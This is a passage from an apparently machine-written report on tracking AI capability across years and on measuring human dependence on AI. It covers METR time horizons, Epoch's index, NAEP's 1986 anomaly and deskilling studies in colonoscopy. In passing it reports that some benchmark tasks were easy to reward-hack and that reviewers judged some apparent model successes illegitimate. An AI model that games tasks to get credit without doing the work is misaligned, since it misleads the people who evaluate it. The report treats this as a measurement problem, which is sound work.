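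Testers who have an old model running must decide whether to test it as people used it at the time or with today's best tools and prompts. Suppose it solves 20 of 100 programming tasks under the original conditions and 35 with modern tools, while a new model solves 65 with the same modern tools. The total improvement is

65 − 20 = (65 − 35) + (35 − 20)

The first bracket is the 30 tasks gained by changing the model, and the second is the 15 gained by giving the old model better tools. The total of 45 measures how much more a programmer can get from AI now than in 2023, while the 30 measures how much the models themselves have improved.

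The split between model and tools depends on which is changed first. If the new model solves only 40 tasks with the old tools, changing the model first gains 20 tasks and then changing the tools gains 25. New models often make better use of new tools, and part of the improvement comes from the combination. Testers who can run all four combinations of old and new models and tools should publish all four scores.

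Modern testing tools can also make an old model look less capable than it is. Developers write these tools for current models, and the instructions may be longer than an early model could read at once. A low score may then reflect a bad fit between the model and the tools, so testers should adapt the tools a little and record how much effort that took.

Which result comes first should depend on the purpose. Original conditions suit a study of how AI affected work in a particular year, because they match what people had then. Modern conditions are better for judging how dangerous a model with public weights could be, since anyone with the weights can add the latest tools.

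The two tests also have different deadlines. Testers who saved a model's answers in the week of its release already have a result under the original conditions. When the company announces a shutdown, these testers should use the remaining months to run the model with the newest tools, because they won't be able to afterwards.

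## Comparing AI models across years when the tests change

After a company shuts down an old model, outside researchers may have only its scores on old tests. To judge progress, they have to compare those scores with newer models' scores on newer tests. The people who run the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has measured pupils' reading since 1970–71, learned in 1986 how easily such a comparison can go wrong.

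NAEP's 1985-86 reading results suggested that 9- and 17-year-olds had become much worse readers in only two years, while 13-year-olds had improved slightly (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, 1988). NAEP had apparently had no similar result in 18 years. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that an investigation into the scores had delayed their release by at least four months.

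The 1986 NAEP assessment reused questions from 1984 but changed their order and context, and Zwick (1992) attributed part of the drop in reading scores to these changes. In a second investigation, *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded that reading had declined only slightly by 1986 and was back at its 1984 level by 1988. According to Education Week (1990), the investigators still did not fully understand the 1986 results, and NAEP decided not to report them. The investigators advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," and recommended counting new questions towards the long-term trend only after two consecutive assessments had used them.

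NAEP could not keep the same test forever, because schools change what they teach, so it has two series. The main one began in 1990 for mathematics and 1992 for reading, and the other allows direct comparisons with the early 1970s. NAGB, the board that oversees NAEP, acknowledges that the two trends do not quite match where they overlap, a discrepancy nobody would have known about with only one series.

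NAEP also lost some trust because of the anomaly. Education Week (1988) quoted the complaint that an assessment isn't doing much good if people respond to a surprising result by looking for other explanations. AI testers have more reason to worry about this because they change far more than the order of the questions. They replace whole benchmarks, the tools that models use, and the software that grades the models.

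### What an archive of tests should hold

To give a new model an old test, researchers need the exact tasks earlier models received, but test sets can change quickly. When METR revised its set of mostly programming tasks in early 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170, changed 53 and added 73. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or errors in their scoring programs, and others were easy to "reward-hack", meaning a model could get credit without doing the work.

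An archive therefore also needs the scoring code and every response. Saved responses let reviewers see how a model got its score. On METR's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes to be illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Finally, the archive should record how long each person spent on each task, including those who failed. METR averages only the successful attempts, but someone who gives up after five hours still provides evidence that the task is hard. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time, which measures the speed of progress, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Assigning harder tasks to stronger programmers might distort the doubling time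 too, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had done this and asked METR for the data.

### Linking two tests through a shared model

Linking places results from different tests on one scale by means of models or tasks that the tests share. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a formula that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. Then

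expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A more capable model should score higher, and the slope determines how much higher. Solving the formula for capability gives

C = D + (1/a) × ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the model's score as a proportion.

Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 130, a new test has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 0.1. One model takes both tests. It scores 80 percent on the old one, so its capability is

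C = 130 + 10 × ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 143.9

It scores only 30 percent on the new test, which must therefore be harder than the model is capable:

D = 143.9 − 10 × ln(0.3 / 0.7) = 152.3

Testers can now compare two models that never took the same test. An early model that scored 40 percent on the old test has a capability of 125.9. A recent model that scores 60 percent on the new test has a capability of 156.4, about 30 points higher.

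The comparison is most vulnerable to error in the shared model's score. If that model had scored 85 percent on the old test instead of 80, its estimated capability would be 147.3. The new test would then seem 3.5 points harder, and every model linked through it would seem 3.5 points better. At 14 points a year, that would add three months of false progress. An error this large is quite likely if the old test has only 100 questions, because the standard error of an 80 percent score is then 4 percentage points.

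Using more shared models reduces the error in the link if their errors are independent. With nine models, the typical error would be a third as large as with one. It also helps to choose models whose scores on both tests are well away from 0 and 100 percent. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50 to 51 percent corresponds to 0.4 points of capability, but a rise from 98 to 99 percent corresponds to 7 points, or half a year of progress, which is too much to infer from one question in a hundred. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent.

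Benchmarks with the same difficulty can still differ in slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch assigns WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. To go from 20 to 80 percent, a model's capability score must rise by about 35 points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models better, while WeirdML can track progress for longer before it saturates.

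In practice Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho, Denain and colleagues introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. They suspect that the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet scored well on them.

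### Two anchor models

Benchmark scores can't determine the scale's origin or unit. The formula depends only on a(C − D), so expected scores stay the same if we add 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every slope. Someone has to choose both the origin and the unit, as Anders Celsius did by using the freezing and boiling points of water to define his temperature scale.

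Epoch uses two anchor models, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. If S and G are their capabilities on the raw scale that comes out of the calculation, a model with raw capability C gets an index score of

130 + 20 × (C − S) / (G − S)

The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues lists raw capabilities that can test this: 2.65 for GPT-5, 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 1.60 for the original GPT-4. With these values, the formula gives GPT-4 a score of 125, close to the 126 in Epoch's data from September 2026, although Epoch has changed its statistical method since the paper. But Anthropic released another Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, with a raw capability of 1.97, and Epoch's description of its method doesn't specify which version is the anchor. The June version fits much better, because using the October one would give GPT-4 a score of only 119. An anchor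 model should always be a dated snapshot, so that readers don't have to work this out.

Anthropic has already retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI is about to shut down GPT-5. The two models' saved scores will still fix the origin and unit of the scale, but nobody outside the two companies will be able to run them on 2027 benchmarks. Estimates of their distance from future models will therefore depend entirely on chains of other models. It would be sensible to add a third reference model with downloadable weights and run it on every new benchmark.

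The anchors' scores are fixed by definition and have no margin of error, so any error in the anchors' measured positions shifts the scores of all the other models instead. If the true gap between the anchors were 10 percent wider than Epoch estimates, Claude Fable 5 would score 159 instead of 162. GPT-4's score would change by less than half a point because it is much closer to an anchor.

A model's score on the index can change even when its own test results don't, because Epoch AI refits the whole scale when new results arrive. Epoch AI may also choose new anchors in the future. Anyone who quotes an index score should give the date of the data, and a historical record should keep every release.

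### Time horizons

METR's time horizon uses almost the same formula, but its difficulty scale comes from timing people. If a task takes a skilled human time t, a model with time horizon h succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The capability is now ln h, the difficulty is ln t and the slope is β. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. With a slope of 1 and a time horizon of two hours, it would succeed at 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. The scale needs no anchor models because it is based on units of time.

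Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people who attempt the tasks as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. They usually work with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would.

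A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance at any particular task can be very different. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people timed had never seen the project before, so a two-hour task would take a new employee two hours, but a colleague who knew the project might need much less.

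The same proportional increase in time horizon may also represent a larger gain in ability on one part of the scale than on another. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold. When they ignored human times and plotted the models' estimated abilities, suitably rescaled, the graph looked almost identical to METR's. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of progress in programming even where the time horizons it reports are doubtful.

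### How METR's trend changed with its tasks

METR produced a second version of its task suite in early 2026, expanding it from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops.

METR estimated new time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available to the public. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets models use tools. METR also left out models that were far behind the best when released, since they would hardly affect the trend. The original GPT-4 is in the new series only because METR had run it on the new tasks, with the old software, before OpenAI withdrew it.

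The new tasks made progress look faster. Since 2023, time horizons had doubled every 165 days on the old suite, but every 131 days on the new one. METR calls this 20 percent faster, but a doubling time that is a fifth shorter means growth is about 26 percent faster. Although neither model had changed, the estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's time horizon was therefore 26 times GPT-4's on the old tasks and 61 times on the new ones.

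Most of the estimates stayed within their old margins of error, but those margins are very wide. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had to reuse the old estimates for models before GPT-4, which makes the agreement less reassuring.

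METR checked how much of the change came from the software. It ran five models on the old tasks with both programs, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with Vivaria. On the new tasks, three models got nearly the same results with both programs. The change therefore came mainly from the switch in tasks, along with ordinary random variation.

METR made a smaller correction in March 2026. Its calculation had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks in the suite, so its curve crosses 50 percent near the longest tasks, and a flatter curve crosses at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less. By Metavert's account, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. METR still had the results,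 so it didn't need to run any models again.

The fitted curve can still give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. METR tried changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50 percent success at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curves lower recent time horizons by up to 35 percent. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these effects, often a factor of two in either direction.

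By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on new, harder tasks whose answers software could check. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and the doubling time was about 110 days, down from 131. Progress has clearly continued well beyond the old limit. It is less clear how much of the drop in doubling time is acceleration, since the earlier change of tasks had shortened it by even more.

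The November update also included work that software can't easily grade. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Human completion times will be harder to collect as tasks get longer. One attempt at a 27-hour task takes a skilled programmer more than three working days, and several people should attempt each task. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its second suite and used estimates for the rest. When it compared such estimates with measured times, about one in five estimates was wrong by more than a factor of four.

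### How well models predict OpenAI's code

OpenAI published a different kind of series in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. Researchers should therefore measure progress by how well models predict text they haven't seen. The usual measure is the average loss,

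L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ is the probability for the second, and so on through all N tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The same quantity is called log-perplexity.

OpenAI measured 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had excluded from their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses are averages per token in natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 percent.

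Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

This measure suits a long series because the text stays the same, nobody has to time programmers or grade answers, and no model is close to predicting every token. OpenAI also tested GPT-3.5 on its current sample, which suggests the company can still run that model internally.

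But the measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then train the model further, for example to reason at length before answering, and this later training doesn't lower the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 was already 24 points above GPT-4, so the loss doesn't reflect most of the progress in AI between 2023 and 2025.

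Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the sudden acceleration in the graph is an artefact of the measurement, a suspicion that also arose with NAEP. OpenAI concedes that its sample is small. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts Ord's explanation but notes that OpenAI's tokenizer changed with GPT-4o. That change came in 2024, so it can't explain an acceleration in 2026, but a new tokenizer can make models harder to compare. If it cuts text into longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would avoid this. A newer model might also predict recent code better because its training text is more recent. OpenAI could check this by repeating the measurement on code from several years.

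### One number for many skills

Epoch's formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests programming, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A highly specialised model can get a low index score even if it is excellent in its own field.

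The assumption works better than one might expect. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81 percent of the variation on average. The index also tracks METR's time horizons. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At 11 to 14 points a year, that implies a doubling every 130 to 166 days, and METR's two estimates for the period since 2023 were 131 and 165 days. The match is so close that it must be partly luck, but two scales designed so differently would hardly agree if general capability were meaningless.

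*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a clearer failure in a similar scale, built from 4,605 scores for 782 models. Zhu compared this scale with how the models ranked on the individual questions of five benchmarks. For chess puzzles, the rank correlation was only 0.098, so overall capability is almost useless for predicting which model is better at them.

An overall index can also come to measure different skills over the years. If new benchmarks increasingly test programming, a company that specialises in programming will rise on the index even if its models improve no faster than anyone else's. Testers should therefore publish separate series for a few skills alongside the overall one.

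### Units that may not be equal

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. To decide whether AI progress is speeding up, we would need a similar scale, on which each point meant the same amount of improvement. Lewis argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

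Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so that in theory going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. But the equal spacing comes from the choice of formula, and the benchmark scores don't require it. Replace every capability C with X = exp(C/10) and every difficulty D with Y = exp(D/10). The expected score becomes

1 / (1 + (Y / X)^(10a))

which is the same for every model on every benchmark. The new scale fits the data equally well, yet steady progress on the old scale is now exponential.

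Which of two gains looks larger can depend entirely on the scale. The index rose 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 12 points from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, so the first gain was twice as large in points. If GPT-4 is assigned a time horizon of 5 minutes and the horizon doubles every 5 points, GPT-5 comes out at about 2 hours 20 minutes and Claude Fable 5 at about 12 hours 15 minutes. In hours, the second gain is more than four times as large as the first. These time horizons are rule-of-thumb conversions, not measurements.

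Zhu estimated how fast the price of AI was falling for a given level of capability. Removing six suspect benchmarks from the capability scale hardly changed the order of the models (the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.998). But it lowered the estimated annual fall in price from 59 percent to 32 percent when Zhu took the capability estimates at face value. With the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the estimate dropped from 40 percent to 29 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance.

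Lewis is right that the points are not like degrees. The 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 are a distance on Epoch's scale, and another reasonable scale could stretch one part of that distance and shrink another. We still know more than the order of the models, because we also know how often each one succeeds at particular tasks, which doesn't depend on the scale. A report on long-term progress should include some of these success rates alongside the index, such as the share of a fixed set of programming problems that each model solved. The order is enough for many decisions, such as those that depend on whether a new model is better than GPT-5 at finding security flaws.

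### Questions that leak

A model trained on a benchmark's questions may score higher than its capability warrants. In the linking example, suppose that training on some of the old test's questions raised the shared model's score from 80 to 85 percent. The new test would then appear 3.5 points harder than it is, and later models that took it would get 3.5 points too many, even if none of them had trained on leaked questions. Adding more shared models would not remove the error if they had all trained on the same leaked questions.

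Zhu looked for signs of leakage in the ten benchmarks that connected older and newer models. The best test would have compared models released before and after each benchmark came out, but seven of the ten were older than almost all the models. Zhu instead checked whether nine of the ten behaved differently for models released in different years. Six did, as they would if questions had leaked. But models from different years also differ in many other ways, so this is only grounds for suspicion. The models' developers had also reported 40 percent of the scores on these ten benchmarks themselves, compared with 19 percent on the others.

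Private questions are the obvious defence against leakage into training data, and METR keeps about 85 percent of its tasks private. Leaving out the public tasks changes the time horizon by only 5 to 10 percent for most models, but it cut the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40 percent, from 12 hours to a little over 7. METR thinks this drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result, rather than leakage. Almost all of the difference came from a handful of tasks about making programs run better, and Opus 4.6 was good at that kind of work elsewhere too. Anthropic also told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

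Test questions are also hard to keep private when a company hosts the model, because testers have to send the questions to that company. METR requires hosts of open-source models not to keep its private tasks. A long series of tests needs similar agreements with every company, and a reserve of questions that no model has received. If models do much better on the used questions than on equally difficult ones from the reserve, testers can stop using the old questions to compare models across years before the error affects later models' scores.

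## Measuring dependence on AI

Even a complete record of what AI models can do would leave out how well people work without them. To follow that, researchers need to measure four things separately:

- Use is how many people or tasks involve AI, and how often.
- The gain from use is how much better people perform with AI than they did before they had it.
- The loss of unaided performance is how much worse they now perform without AI than they did before they had it.
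- The ability to recover is how quickly and how fully they would return to their old level if they lost access to AI.

How often people use AI is the easiest measure of dependence to collect and the least informative. Someone who consults a chatbot once a month for a task they have forgotten how to do would find it harder to give up than someone who asks it twenty trivial questions a day and could easily do without the answers.

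### A gain that is partly a loss

In the earlier example, a clinic's staff read 70% of scans correctly before it bought an AI system. Suppose the clinic tests them twice more, in the first month with the system and two years later.

| | Correct with AI | Correct without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | – | 70 | – |
| First month | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Two years later | 90 | 60 | 30 |

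Half of the increase of 20 in the last column comes from the staff getting worse at reading scans alone, so a manager who looks only at that column will wrongly conclude that the system has become three times as useful. To detect this, the clinic needs the 70 in the first row. Switching the AI on and off at random wouldn't reveal the decline, because both halves of such an experiment take place after adoption.

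Now suppose the clinic loses the system for good. The staff start 10 correct readings below their old level, and practice gradually closes the gap. If the gap shrinks at a steady rate, then after t weeks it is

(U₀ − U₁) × e^(−t/τ)

where U₀ is the old unaided score of 70, U₁ is the present one of 60, and τ is the recovery time, in which the gap shrinks by 63 percent. Added up over all the weeks that follow, the shortfall comes to (U₀ − U₁) × τ. If the clinic reads 100 scans a week, a recovery time of four weeks means about 40 extra errors, and a recovery time of a year means about 520. Two clinics with the same unaided score could therefore suffer very different harm.

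Some skills may not come back without retraining. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence that AI reduces unaided performance comes from a Polish study. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how often doctors working without AI found adenomas, which are bowel growths that can turn into cancer.

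At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. As part of a trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared unaided performance on the days without AI with performance in the three months before the system was introduced. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the system arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

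Before adoption, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 they performed without AI. That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. On days with AI, the figure was 25.3 percent. Anyone who compared only the days with and without AI would credit the system with a gain of 2.9 points, but the earlier rate allows us to split that gain:

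25.3 − 22.4 = (25.3 − 28.4) + (28.4 − 22.4)

The first bracket is −3.1, so the doctors did worse with AI than they had before they used it, though a difference that size could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overstated the benefit of AI in colonoscopy, because regular exposure to AI had made the doctors worse at the unaided procedures used for comparison.

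The centres' workload changed as well as their use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the decline.

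The later patients were also slightly younger, and doctors found adenomas less than half as often in people under 60 as in older people. The decline remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, but they only separated patients under 60 from the rest. Regression to the mean may have contributed too, since the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 percent, had the largest fall. No centre went without AI throughout, so we can't tell how much the rate would have changed without it. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before, so it is unclear how much the decline harmed patients.

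*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill through AI. The closest follow-up is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

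Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent after they lost access to it. Among the six experienced doctors, it changed little, from 28.3 to 26.7 and then 27.2 percent. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a lasting fall of up to about 5 points, so a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is quite possible.

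Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish decline may therefore have been a temporary lapse in attention that would have faded once they stopped using AI. That is plausible, but the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they paid it little attention and had no chance to become dependent.

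The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. Their last phase came about 17 months after their first, on average, and doctors at that career stage would normally be expected to improve in that time. An unchanged score could mean AI did no harm, or that it prevented some of the improvement they would otherwise have made. Only a comparison with a group that learned without AI could settle this. Three of the seven also performed at most 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

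### What the productivity figures missed

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed a North American hospital system through its first year with AI software that drafts radiotherapy plans, which determine how much radiation reaches a tumour and the healthy tissue around it. Forty-two specialists and administrators took part in interviews, workshops and sessions where they thought aloud as they worked.

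By the hospital's own measures, the software made planning 15 percent faster and the plans slightly better. But one dosimetrist, a specialist who draws up the plans, used to prepare three or four candidates by hand and now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. No errors resulted, so this change didn't show up in the hospital's figures. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less skilled at planning by hand. During a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI. They managed it but took longer than they used to.

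This is weaker evidence than the colonoscopy data. The workshop exercise was informal and involved very few people, and most of the other evidence of lost skill is specialists' reports about themselves. During the year, the researchers also added a display to the software showing who had made each decision and why, to discourage over-reliance. The decline might have been steeper without it. A hospital could get much better evidence by timing its dosimetrists on ten standard cases before installing such software, then timing them again on similar cases every few months.

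Some participants found their own ways to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without AI. Another ran a weekly bet in which whoever came closest to predicting the AI's plan won a free coffee. Writing down the predictions would also have made the bet an easy way to test whether the team's judgement was holding up. But when a physicist argued for regular practice time, an administrator replied that it would be hard to sell when they were 15% faster.

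### When people won't work without AI

To measure the gain from AI, researchers need people who are still willing to work without it. In early 2025, METR recruited experienced open-source programmers, let them choose their own tasks, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). METR began a second experiment that August but reported that its results were unreliable, mainly because more programmers refused to do half their work without AI (METR 2026).

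Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they had held some tasks back from the experiment because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

This kind of selection can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 10 percent of the time on five of them and 80 percent on the other five, cutting the total from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45 percent. If the programmer keeps four of the five tasks on which AI helps most out of the experiment, the remaining six take 60 hours without AI and 47 with it, so the measured saving is only 22 percent.

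In METR's second experiment, the ten returning programmers were an estimated 18 percent faster with AI, and the 47 new ones 4 percent faster. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away, so we can't attribute every refusal to take part to AI. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report how long any one task had taken.

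Refusing to work without AI may be a sign of dependence, but it doesn't show that the person has lost any skill. One programmer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, and someone used to taking an Uber can presumably still walk.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and tasks that participants can't choose. Assigning the tasks would stop people holding back the work they least want to do without AI, though the tasks may be less like real work. METR could also assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce bias from task selection but make it even harder to recruit the people who rely on AI most.

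### Outages and bans

An outage takes AI away from everyone who uses a service, including people who would never volunteer for an experiment. Lin Pengkai, Cheng Qiang and Zhao Yue studied eight major ChatGPT outages that occurred during US stock trading hours between February and August 2023. *Generative AI and the stock market*, by Chong, reports that trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent. The fall began about half an hour into the outages and was larger for companies that had released news that day, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by He, reports a 5.6 percent fall in trading by private investors.

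These are good measures of use that don't rely on surveys, but they don't measure lost skill well. The outages lasted about two hours on average, so investors may have been able to read the news themselves and simply waited for ChatGPT to return. Trading volume also doesn't show whether investors made better or worse decisions.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 lasted longer. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared the output of more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after losing ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) examined the same ban with data on 88,022 users and concluded that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4 percent.

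Two studies of the same event disagree about whether losing AI made programmers worse off overall, which is worrying. The ban came only four months after ChatGPT's release, too early for most people to have forgotten much, and determined users could get around it by disguising their location. A similar ban today would probably have a much larger effect.

Natural experiments are most useful when someone recorded performance before AI arrived. One company had such records for its customer-support agents, who later received suggested replies from an AI system. When the system went down, the agents were still more productive than they had been before they first used it, apparently because they had learned from the suggestions.

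Researchers can also ask people to give up AI for a while. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, went without AI models for four working days and kept diaries. The participants often underestimated how long tasks would take without AI. They accepted lower standards in their writing, and some postponed work until the study was over. One said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment due that week. Even this small study had the same problem as METR's, because people could avoid taking part on the days when they needed AI most.

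### Use across a whole economy

Government surveys cover far more people, but they measure use rather than dependence. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a nationally representative sample of firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The survey asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services" until November 2025, when the question was changed to cover "any of its business functions", according to the Federal Reserve (2026). A bakery that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

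At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and actual use at the end of June was in line with that. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports about 18 percent for the end of the year. According to TechInformed, a change in the survey's wording alone almost doubled reported use and makes a direct comparison impossible, so the two figures don't establish that adoption doubled in six months.

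Real growth was fast before the break, at 68 percent in the year to September 2025 by Allen's account. It seems to have slowed afterwards. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts use at 17 to 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026. The broader question is probably better, since firms use AI for much more than making their products. Asking both versions side by side for a few months would have let statisticians join the two series.

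The answer also depends on who is counted. In the Census Bureau's more detailed survey from the winter of 2025–26, 18 percent of firms used AI, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that the figure rose to 32 percent when firms were weighted by number of employees. In a separate survey of individuals, which Allen also cites, about 41 percent said they used generative AI for work. All three figures can be correct, so anyone tracking adoption should choose one measure and use it consistently.

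Anthropic's Economic Index comes a little closer to measuring dependence. It classifies conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved and by whether people hand over a whole task or work through it with the model. A growing share of tasks handed over could be an early warning that people are getting less practice. But the index covers only one company's users, and neither it nor the estimates of AI use from excess vocabulary in scientific papers can show how well people would do the same work alone.

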